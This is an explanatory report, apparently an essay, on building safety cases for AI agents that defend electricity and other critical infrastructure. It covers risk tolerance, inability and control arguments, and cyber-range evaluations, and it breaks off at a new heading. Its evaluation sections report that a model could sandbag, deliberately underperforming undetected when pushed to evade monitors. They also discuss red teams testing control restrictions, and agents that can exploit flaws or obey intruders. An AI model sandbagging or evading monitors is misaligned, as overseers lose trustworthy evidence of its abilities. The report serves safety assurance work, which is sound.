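# Safety cases for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure

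## Defensive AI agents, critical infrastructure and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms and chemical works, often because regulators will not let them operate without one. Researchers have more recently begun to sketch safety cases for AI. In August 2024 AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI models, described these as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. It also announced plans to draft them for models more advanced than any that then existed.

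An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses its own next step and carries it out with software tools. A defensive agent does this to find flaws in an organisation's systems, or to monitor, repair or otherwise protect them. The British government and two of the largest AI companies want such agents, or the models behind them, to protect essential services. An agent's mistake there can cut off electricity, just as an attack can, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent may act, and on what grounds. A safety case sets out those grounds in writing so that others can check and dispute them.

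### What a defensive agent does

A defensive agent tests systems by attacking them. It scans a network for machines that respond, identifies the software they run, looks for flaws and tries to exploit them. Security firms have long sold this service, called penetration testing, using human testers. The agent also checks logs and network traffic for signs of an intruder. If it finds one, it contains the intrusion, for example by disconnecting the infected machine from the network or disabling a stolen account. It repairs flaws by changing a setting, installing a supplier's software patch or writing its own fix.

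Finding flaws, checking repairs and containing intruders all take offensive skill, so an agent that is good at this work could also break into the network it guards. A scanner that only compares version numbers with a list of known flaws will report many that no attacker could use on that network, and it will miss any that nobody has listed. A defender has to try to exploit a flaw to learn whether it matters, then try again after the repair to check that it holds. Containment draws on the same knowledge, because a defender who finds one infected machine must work out where the intruder probably went next. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, treats penetration testing and the search for flaws as offensive techniques used for defence. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*,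 defenders generally limit the risk of using these techniques by testing applications before they go live and reporting the flaws to the development team.

Human teams already do these jobs, and the argument for agents rests mainly on speed. In a post covered by The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC warned that attackers can use AI to cut the time needed for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes. The evidence from real incidents is less alarming so far. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC had also seen no use of AI in real attacks that opened up a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses,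 it’s revealed them* (2026), a trade body's summary of the agency's annual review.

### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would quickly harm a large population. GCHQ counts energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services as critical infrastructure for its planned defence programme, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He said that in the year to May 2026 his agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and that it believed about three quarters had links to states.

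Much critical infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. In an electrical substation, sensors measure the current on each line. A protection relay, a small dedicated computer, opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the current is too high. A data link lets staff in a distant control room see the readings and open or close the breaker themselves.

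Unlike office computers, which can restart at night, a substation has to supply customers around the clock, so engineers who need to restart a controller must first shift the load to another line or arrange an outage, sometimes months ahead. The equipment is also old, because owners buy it to last for decades, and its maker may have stopped issuing patches long ago. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell says that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. The article also cites the NCSC's annual review, which found that the energy sector has many legacy systems that were never meant to connect to the internet. Some controllers of that generation carry out any correctly formed command they receive, without requiring a password.

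Testing is harder too. A software company can copy its whole service into a test environment and let an agent break the copy, but few electricity companies own a spare substation. A test bench with one relay of each model will not behave like several hundred relays in service. Testing on live equipment is risky because a probe that would not affect an office server can freeze an old controller.

A defensive agent's mistakes can have physical consequences. In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distributors moved from office computers to the control systems and opened breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A defensive agent with the same access could cause the same blackout by accident. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security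 company Forescout similarly warned that a mistaken response can disrupt operational technology, medical systems and government systems as badly as the intruder would have.

### The example utility

The example utility is an invented electricity distributor. It takes power from the national high-voltage grid and delivers it to homes, factories and a hospital. Its office network connects staff laptops and carries email, billing and maps of the cables. A control room, staffed day and night, monitors and switches the electricity network through data links to 200 substations. Some of the controllers and relays in those substations are this year's models, and others are decades old. A firewall between the office network and the control room lets only approved traffic pass.

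The utility wants to deploy an agent that is allowed to probe systems for flaws, isolate machines from the network, revoke user accounts and install patches. An AI company, the developer, trains and provides the model. The utility, as the operator, deploys the agent and is accountable to its customers for the supply. None of these powers would be unusual in an office, but at a utility, revoking an account during an overnight storm may lock out the only engineer on call.

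### What is in use and what is only planned

Britain's plan, Cyber Shield, aims furthest, since it ends with agents that repair flaws in national infrastructure by themselves. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced it in April 2026, and the NCSC set out its requirements on 7 July. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them as attacks unfold, a division that copies the red and blue teams of human security exercises. The organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents. The NCSC listed six capabilities that the programme needs, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* give in slightly different words:

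1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to trust it with significant changes to live systems.
2. Federated agents, which answer to separate organisations but can communicate securely with one another and take part in national operations.
3. Agents that discover flaws and mitigate them at a scale beyond human teams.
4. Real-time sharing between organisations, so that what one learns about an intruder helps the others to detect and contain the same one.
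5. Automated scanning of the internet addresses of critical British networks for exposed flaws.
6. Automated national countermeasures, such as blocking domains known to be malicious.

Only part of this exists. The Record reports that automated scanning already runs in some form but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions will need significant progress in research. The agency intends to start by finding flaws and automate repair later, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The dates are not firm. GCHQ spoke in May of a system running within five years, the July plan gave no timeline, and in November techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* described a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) puts funding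 for the first phase at £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund, and mentions early work on a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies could deploy new tools. A smaller NCSC effort, Project DROMOS, has already piloted using AI to search government code for flaws.

OpenAI's Daybreak gives vetted defenders access to the company's models for authorised security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement, but does not say how many are utilities. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, and it wants them to use the subsidised access within six months. Its priorities include operators of water systems and electricity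 grids, local governments and community banks. A training scheme for public bodies and water systems is still a pilot. In OpenAI's model of good practice, which it calls a Defense Factory, agents find and validate flaws and prepare tested fixes for review. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many of these organisations also need more staff who understand how to protect physical systems, a need that subsidised software will not meet.

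Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, focuses further up the supply chain, on widely used software that infrastructure relies on. Anthropic gave large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. None of the three programmes has announced an agent that now changes live OT without human approval. People use the models to find flaws and prepare repairs, then decide whether to apply them.

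Practitioners question how soon that will change. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching will keep defence from running at true machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to sustain the cost. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, said that most breaches come from weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfiguration, much of which an AI agent would not flag as a technical flaw. James Mackay of MetaCompliance told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the tools will arrive or how far they will act without human oversight. All three work for firms that sell security products or services, and they were reacting to announcements because there was no system to try.

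A more serious doubt comes from inside NCSC, the agency building Cyber Shield. In September it published *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. As Martin recounts the argument, an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success because the exploit either works or does not, while defence often has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive action affects the live system, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption that the defender feared. A human therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts, and to judge any automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In his view, making autonomous action safe enough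 was still an unsolved problem. ITPro reports that he wants researchers to find a way to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk.

### Where safety cases come from

Other industries have faced similar demands for proof of safety. In Britain, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites in 1959, two years after the reactor fire at Windscale. A licence holder today must justify the safety of its plant in writing, from design to decommissioning.

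The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, removed a safety valve from the pipework of one of two pumps and closed the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the one with the missing valve, because the permit recording its removal had not reached them. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before and missed the weakness in the permit system.

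Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified the major hazards and brought them under control. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. It was no longer enough for a company to fit the equipment that the rules prescribed; it had to explain why its own platform was safe. When the government broke up British Rail in 1994, it also required safety cases from the track owner and the train companies. A system of safety certificates and authorisations replaced the railway safety cases in 2006.

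The railway precedent matters for AI because several companies shared responsibility, and all of them could overlook the same danger. The example utility knows its substations but has never seen the inside of the model, while the developer knows the model but has never seen the inside of the substations.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is whatever supports it, such as a test result, a measurement or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if sound, means the claim is true. The top claim is the statement that the whole case is meant to establish, and its premises are the claims that must all hold for it to follow. A top claim is far too broad to test directly, so authors break it down until each piece is small enough to settle with evidence.

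One small claim from the example utility is that control-room staff can still see and switch all 200 substations, no matter which machine the agent isolates. This claim follows from three sub-claims.

- **The agent can isolate only machines on an approved list.** Evidence: the settings of the isolation tool, and a test in which engineers instructed the agent to isolate machines off the list and the tool refused.
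- **Every machine on the list belongs to the office network.** Evidence: a check by hand, machine by machine.
- **The control room needs nothing from the office network.** Evidence: a night on which engineers disconnected the office network and the control room carried on as usual.

The logic is sound, so a critic has to challenge the sub-claims, and the third is weak. Suppose that control-room staff log in through a password server in the office network. Everybody had already logged in on the night of the test, so it passed, but the morning shift would have been locked out. Safety engineers call this a defeater, which is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The utility can address this one by giving the control room its own password server and repeating the test across a change of shift.

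### Safety and security

In this field, a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm and secure if no attacker succeeds against it. The two often go together, but the example utility can improve one while weakening the other. Suppose it also let the agent isolate control-room machines, and the agent found malicious software on the workstation that staff use for switching. Isolating the workstation would shut the attacker out, but if a storm had just brought a live line down across a road, it would also stop staff from cutting the current from that desk. Conversely, a substation controller that still has its factory password may run for twenty years without hurting anyone, but that record is little evidence that it will stay safe once somebody tries the password.

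The two disciplines also reason differently. Safety engineers often work from failure rates. If a relay rarely sticks, two independent relays will very rarely stick at the same time. Security engineers have to consider an attacker who looks for a flaw that both relays share and exploits it when a failure would do the most harm, such as on the coldest evening of the winter.

Safety and security cannot be assessed separately for a defensive agent. An intruder who took control of the agent would gain all of its powers, so a security failure would endanger the public. Even without an intruder, the agent could black out a district by installing a patch at the wrong time. Taking its powers away also creates a risk, because an intruder whom nobody isolates has longer to reach the breakers. A utility that asked only for security might accept an agent that disconnected every substation from the network,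 while a utility that asked only that the agent itself do no harm could leave it switched off.

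## What the case must claim, and why it cannot rest on weak capability

Before the example utility can argue that its agent is acceptably safe, it has to say how much risk it would accept. The definition of a safety case fixes the use and the setting but not the amount of risk.

### How much risk Britain tolerates

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has put figures on acceptable risk. It developed the approach for nuclear power stations and later applied it to other industries, but warned that the nuclear limits would not suit every risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is HSE's fullest statement of the approach.

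HSE divides risks into three regions according to how likely they are to kill any one person in a year. For members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good of society, anything above about 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable, however large the benefits. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. Below about 1 in a million, HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for more precautions. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, and HSE gives the production of electricity as an example. The company must then assess the risk properly, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep it under review.

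The courts have given little guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means. According to HSE, the main case is Edwards v National Coal Board, which concerned the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. In practice this test favours safety, because a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

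Suppose the example utility could have a second engineer check every patch the agent proposes for a substation. The check would cost £50,000 a year, and the utility estimates that it would prevent one death every 50 years. At HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million for each death prevented, the benefit is worth £20,000 a year. The cost is two and a half times the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate, and the check would also prevent some outages that kill nobody. The utility should probably pay for it.

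HSE's limits apply to individuals, so the utility also has to decide whose risk to calculate. Suppose the agent's mistakes black out a particular district once in 20 years, and a resident who depends on a ventilator at home has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each time. That resident's added risk is 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable only if the utility has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If a healthy neighbour has a one in a million chance of dying in the same blackout, their added risk is 1 in 20 million a year. An average over the whole district would understate the risk to the most vulnerable residents.

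HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the figure on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable for people living around the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and says it applies directly only to major industrial installations. A utility that applied the limit to a winter blackout would have to justify the comparison.

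These limits seldom decide a case by themselves. In the late 1990s, gas in the home and elsewhere killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. The public might react in the same way to a blackout caused by an AI agent, even if the blackout harmed no one. HSE calls the limits guidelines to interpret with common sense, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, objects to how industry uses them.

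Nobody has the data to estimate how often a defensive agent will cause a blackout, and HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. The utility would need about 60 years without a blackout caused by the agent to show, from the agent's record alone and with 95% confidence, that it blacks out the district less than once in 20 years. The utility will therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as tests and physical limits on what the agent can do. The HSE figures also do not cover a blackout in which nobody dies, so the utility needs its own limit for lost supply.

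### The developer's standard

OpenAI applied a different test in September 2026 before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The test, set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI considers two routes to severe cyber harm. Malicious people may use the model to attack hardened systems, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

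The announcement gives no probability for either route, and the company judges for itself whether it has met the standard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offers 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe during a set period of use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) prefers a threshold stated in words. It argues that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier models, so tying test results to a number would suggest more rigour than exists.

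That is a fair reason for a developer not to publish a figure for all uses of a model, but the utility has less excuse because it knows how many customers each substation supplies, which of them depend on medical equipment and how long crews take to restore power. The utility is also responsible for preventing smaller harms than the attacks that worry OpenAI, such as a district losing electricity for an evening. It can use OpenAI's judgement as evidence about the model, but it still has to argue that this agent is safe on its own network.

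### Whether deploying is safer than waiting

HSE also requires a comparison with the alternatives, because a precaution against one danger can create another. Banning one solvent, for instance, may push its users towards a more hazardous one. Leaving the agent switched off is also risky if attackers are using AI and human defenders cannot keep up.

OpenAI bases much of its argument for giving utilities its models on a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps with AI before attackers exploit them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the models, but AISI's tests support the claim that the window is short. AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap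 had been six to ten months. A developer that restricts its best model to vetted defenders therefore gives them a lead of several months over attackers who rely on open models.

A lead of that length is less useful in a substation than in an office, because engineers have to wait for an outage to restart a controller, and by then attackers may have a model that finds the same flaw. OpenAI concedes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that a fix protects a system only once it reaches production. The lead probably matters most for changes that the utility can make within days, such as tightening a firewall rule or replacing a factory password. This fits OpenAI's report that, after attacks on several American water systems, teams used its models to review code and configurations and to develop and confirm fixes while water service continued.

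How much the agent reduces risk depends on how often attackers would otherwise succeed, and the evidence on that is poor. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers a review by Kaspersky's industrial security team of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware. Only a handful reached the machinery, and these differed from the rest in how well the attacker understood the equipment. Kaspersky's researchers called many attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy", but the article warns that tools to supply the missing knowledge are now available. Past attacks may therefore understate the danger to the example utility by an unknown amount.

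A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *a* be the number of blackouts a year that attackers would cause without the agent, *b* the number they would cause with it, and *g* the number that the agent would cause itself. If all the blackouts are equally serious, deploying the agent helps only if

*g* < *a* − *b*.

Suppose attackers would cause one blackout in 50 years and the agent would halve that rate. Then *a* is 0.02, *b* is 0.01, and the agent must cause fewer than one blackout in 100 years. If attackers would cause only one in 500 years, the agent must cause fewer than one in 1,000. Whether the agent passes therefore depends on a baseline that the utility cannot measure, and a developer eager for a sale will tend to assume a high one.

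Another objection is fairness. The utility and the developer choose to deploy the agent, while customers, patients and passers-by bear much of the risk, often without knowing the agent exists. A lower total can still leave some of them worse off. If the agent prevented several citywide attacks but repeatedly cut power to the street of the resident on a ventilator, the total would fall while that resident's risk rose above 1 in 10,000. HSE's upper limit exists for such cases and applies whatever the benefits, because a comparison of costs and benefits doesn't cap the risk to any one person.

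The comparison must also be with the best alternative. The example utility could let an agent find flaws and draft repairs while its own engineers decide what to install. This would provide much of the benefit of the defender's window without letting the agent change a substation. The utility should justify each power it gives the agent separately. It may find that letting the agent isolate an infected office laptop within seconds is worth the risk, but letting it patch relays without approval is not.

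The agent must satisfy the comparative argument as well as the limit on individual risk. An agent that makes matters worse should stay off, but one that makes a badly defended network safer may still be too dangerous.

### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Once the utility has set a maximum level of risk, it needs an argument that the agent stays below it. Clymer and colleagues sort such arguments into four categories.

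In an inability argument, the developer or operator claims that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. In a control argument, they accept that the system might cause it if left unrestricted, but claim that the restrictions around it prevent this. They assign a red team, people whose job is to attack the arrangement, to find a way past those restrictions.

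A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. The evidence comes from observing its behaviour in many situations. This evidence has two main weaknesses: conditions in service may differ from those in the tests, and a rare, untested input may set off a disastrous response. Both would concern the example utility, because the agent may never have encountered a storm that takes out a third of the utility's lines.

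A deference argument relies on a second AI system, the adviser, to judge whether the agent is safe. Its author must show that the adviser judges safety at least as reliably as human experts and reports its judgement honestly. This offers the utility little at present, because the utility would first need a convincing case for the adviser, and an adviser built by the same developer might share the agent's blind spots.

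Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these families roughly in that order as models improve. Inability is the simplest to argue, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control. A red team can vouch for restrictions only if the attacks it finds are at least as good as the system's own, which becomes hard to justify when the system matches human experts. The paper is about AI systems that manipulate people, but the same reasoning applies to hacking. Restrictions can still be useful. An agent with no physical connection to a breaker cannot open it, however capable the agent is, but a software restriction may have flaws of the kind the agent is good at finding.

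### How an inability argument works for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI turned the inability argument into a template for cyber risk. Its main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template first separates conventional attacks from previously unseen kinds. Developers cannot test for unseen kinds in advance, so they must watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline. For conventional attacks, the template breaks the claim into narrower ones that tests can settle.

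The developer begins with risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method of causing harm and a target. In the main example, a technically able person with no security training uses the AI model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the AI model raises this person's performance to at least that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

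Developers cannot safely test this by having amateurs attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks that stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them, and the developer could draw some of them from Cybench, a public collection. To interpret the scores, evaluators also need to know how an amateur and an apprentice would do without the model.

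The next choice is the evaluation setting. People can attempt the tasks with the model's help, or the model can work as an agent, alone or with some human guidance. Testing only the first could miss a danger, because a skilled attacker might build an agent that is more capable than a person chatting with the model. The evaluators must also draw out the model's best performance by giving it tools, improving its instructions and training it further on similar tasks. They also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

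If the model still scores below the threshold, the argument is that it fails the proxy tasks, so it cannot lift an amateur to the level of an apprentice, so this risk model is no cause for concern. Each step needs its own support, including evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly, and a hostile state may hold secret data that would let it train the model better than the evaluators could. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as true or false, but they suggest attaching probabilities.

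They did not present this as a complete guarantee. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a general model that many people can use in open-ended ways, and it does not claim that the argument would be sufficient either. But such an argument was a reasonable place to start for the models of 2024.

### Why a defensive agent cannot use it

The example utility wants an agent that finds flaws in critical infrastructure and checks whether they are exploitable. The template's main risk model describes attackers using the same skills. An agent that failed the discovery and exploitation tests would satisfy the template, but it would be of little use to the utility. An inability argument has to hold without any safeguards, so it cannot rely on training the model to refuse criminal requests.

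The best models have also outgrown the template's tests. Anthropic's Mythos became the first to complete every task in Cybench, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. OpenAI then went further and gave Astra the highest rating in its own framework. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

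- Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete cyberattack on hardened targets.

The evidence came from benchmarks and from tests led by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra built an exploit that escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and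 ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Results from an outside test were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, covers 226 challenges against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The two models performed almost equally on tasks that tested evasion, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets.

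That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating, which refers to hardened systems. The explanation may be that the targets differed. For example, Irregular switched off the browser's content sandbox in the case it describes, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra escaped one. The example utility does not need to resolve this, because some of its substation controllers are not hardened and obey any correctly formed command. A model below the Critical level could therefore still cut off a town's power.

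Low scores would be weak evidence in any case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI also found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose, or sandbag, without them noticing. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had called sandbagging hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do it. OpenAI saw the behaviour mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, and Astra did well in separate honeypot tests of whether it would misbehave. Even so, evaluators can no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that models are incapable of it.

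If the utility chose a weaker model, its agent would miss flaws that attackers with better models could find. A weaker model might still be sensible for summarising threat reports, which takes no offensive skill, but it could not do the job described in this case.

### Attacks on simulated industrial controls

One narrower inability argument remains, which is that a model might be expert at breaking into office networks but know too little about pumps and breakers to cause physical damage, the obstacle Kaspersky saw in human attackers. This argument is hard to rely on given results from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long attack by itself.

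AISI used two ranges. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network, and the attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. It reports that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it when AISI first tested GPT-5.5.

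That changed in May 2026, when AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. In AISI's latest testing, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two of ten in the earlier round. OpenAI has since reported seven of ten for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range.

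These were easier targets than a real utility. The networks were small, and the model started with a foothold inside them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that there were no active defenders or security monitoring, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Three successes in ten attempts on one simulation are also weak evidence of how often an attack on a real substation would work. But an inability argument needs evidence that the model cannot carry out such attacks, and the best available evidence suggests that it can. Better tests may follow from Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI agents in power systems and operational technology that the U.S. Department of Energy announced in July 2026 in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

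Even a sound inability argument might not hold for long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend. Part of the improvement on the ranges came from a later version of a model AISI had already tested, so the utility could not assume that a developer's update would leave the agent's abilities unchanged.

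### The top claim and its five premises

The utility therefore has to assume that its agent could cause a blackout, and argue that it will not do so too often. It also has to name the powers and the network to which the argument applies. Its top claim might read as follows:

> For the next twelve months, the agent may probe systems, isolate machines, revoke accounts and install patches on the listed parts of the utility's network. Using the agent this way exposes no one to an unacceptable risk and keeps lost supply within the agreed limit. The utility has reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The public is safer than if engineers used the best tools that cannot make changes by themselves.

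Five premises have to hold for this claim to follow.

1. **The hazards are known.** The utility has identified the ways in which the agent's actions, or its failure to act, could lead to injury or a loss of supply. These include ordinary mistakes, such as revoking the account of the only engineer on call.
2. **The agent's authority is limited.** It cannot reach or change anything whose failure would cause unacceptable harm, whatever it tries to do. This is a control argument, and it has to hold against an agent that is good at finding flaws.
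3. **The agent stays in scope.** Some harmful actions will remain technically possible, since an agent that can install patches can install a bad one. The utility needs evidence that the agent keeps to the systems and tasks it has been authorised to handle, which calls for a trustworthiness argument.
4. **The agent defends without causing outages.** It finds and contains enough attacks to justify its risks, and its authorised actions rarely interrupt supply. Weak capability would count against the agent here.
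5. **Nobody else can take it over.** An intruder, a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier cannot turn the agent's access against the utility.

If any one of these premises fails, the top claim can fail too. An agent may stay within its scope and still install a patch that freezes 30 relays. A skilful, obedient agent may also follow orders from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. The tests behind the third premise would then be little help, because they measured how the agent behaves when the utility gives the orders.

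The first premise, that the hazard list is complete, affects more of the case than the others because engineers set limits, design tests and plan defences for the hazards on that list. If the list omits the password server that the control room shares with the office, the agent can pass every test and still lock the morning shift out of the control system.

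## Finding the hazards of a defensive agent, step by step

The example utility needs a method for finding the agent's hazards, because its engineers have never worked with an agent like this, and a list of their worries would mostly contain accidents they had seen before. One suitable method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts work out who or what controls each process, then ask how each command could do harm.

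### Losses, hazards, causes and safeguards

A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a blackout or a leak of customers' records. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear plant. The hazard is a release of radioactive material from the plant. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers cannot control.

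A hazard must be a state that the designers never want. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flying is not a hazard, because an aircraft that never flew would be useless. A hazard should also describe the system as a whole. "The brakes fail" is a cause, and analysts who list it as a hazard will look for ways brakes can break and may overlook other reasons an aircraft cannot stop.

A cause is whatever brings about the hazard, such as a broken part, a design mistake, a misunderstanding or an attack. A safeguard prevents a cause from producing the hazard, or limits the harm if it does. At the example utility, one hazard is that nobody can switch a substation. A dead data link could cause this, and a backup radio link is a safeguard. The loss might be the death of the resident on a ventilator in a blackout that staff could not end in time.

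Security specialists also use the terms "vulnerability" and "threat", which are easy to confuse with "hazard". NIST, the American standards institute, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit or trigger. It defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, for example by unauthorised access. A substation controller that obeys commands without a password is a vulnerability, and an intruder looking for such controllers is a threat. The hazard is that someone without authority can operate switches on the electricity network.

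A hazard can also arise without an intruder or a software flaw. For example, an agent working exactly as the utility configured it could cut the control room off from a substation during a storm. So the utility cannot use the agent's own scan results as its list of hazards, however many vulnerabilities the scans find.

### What the older methods would miss

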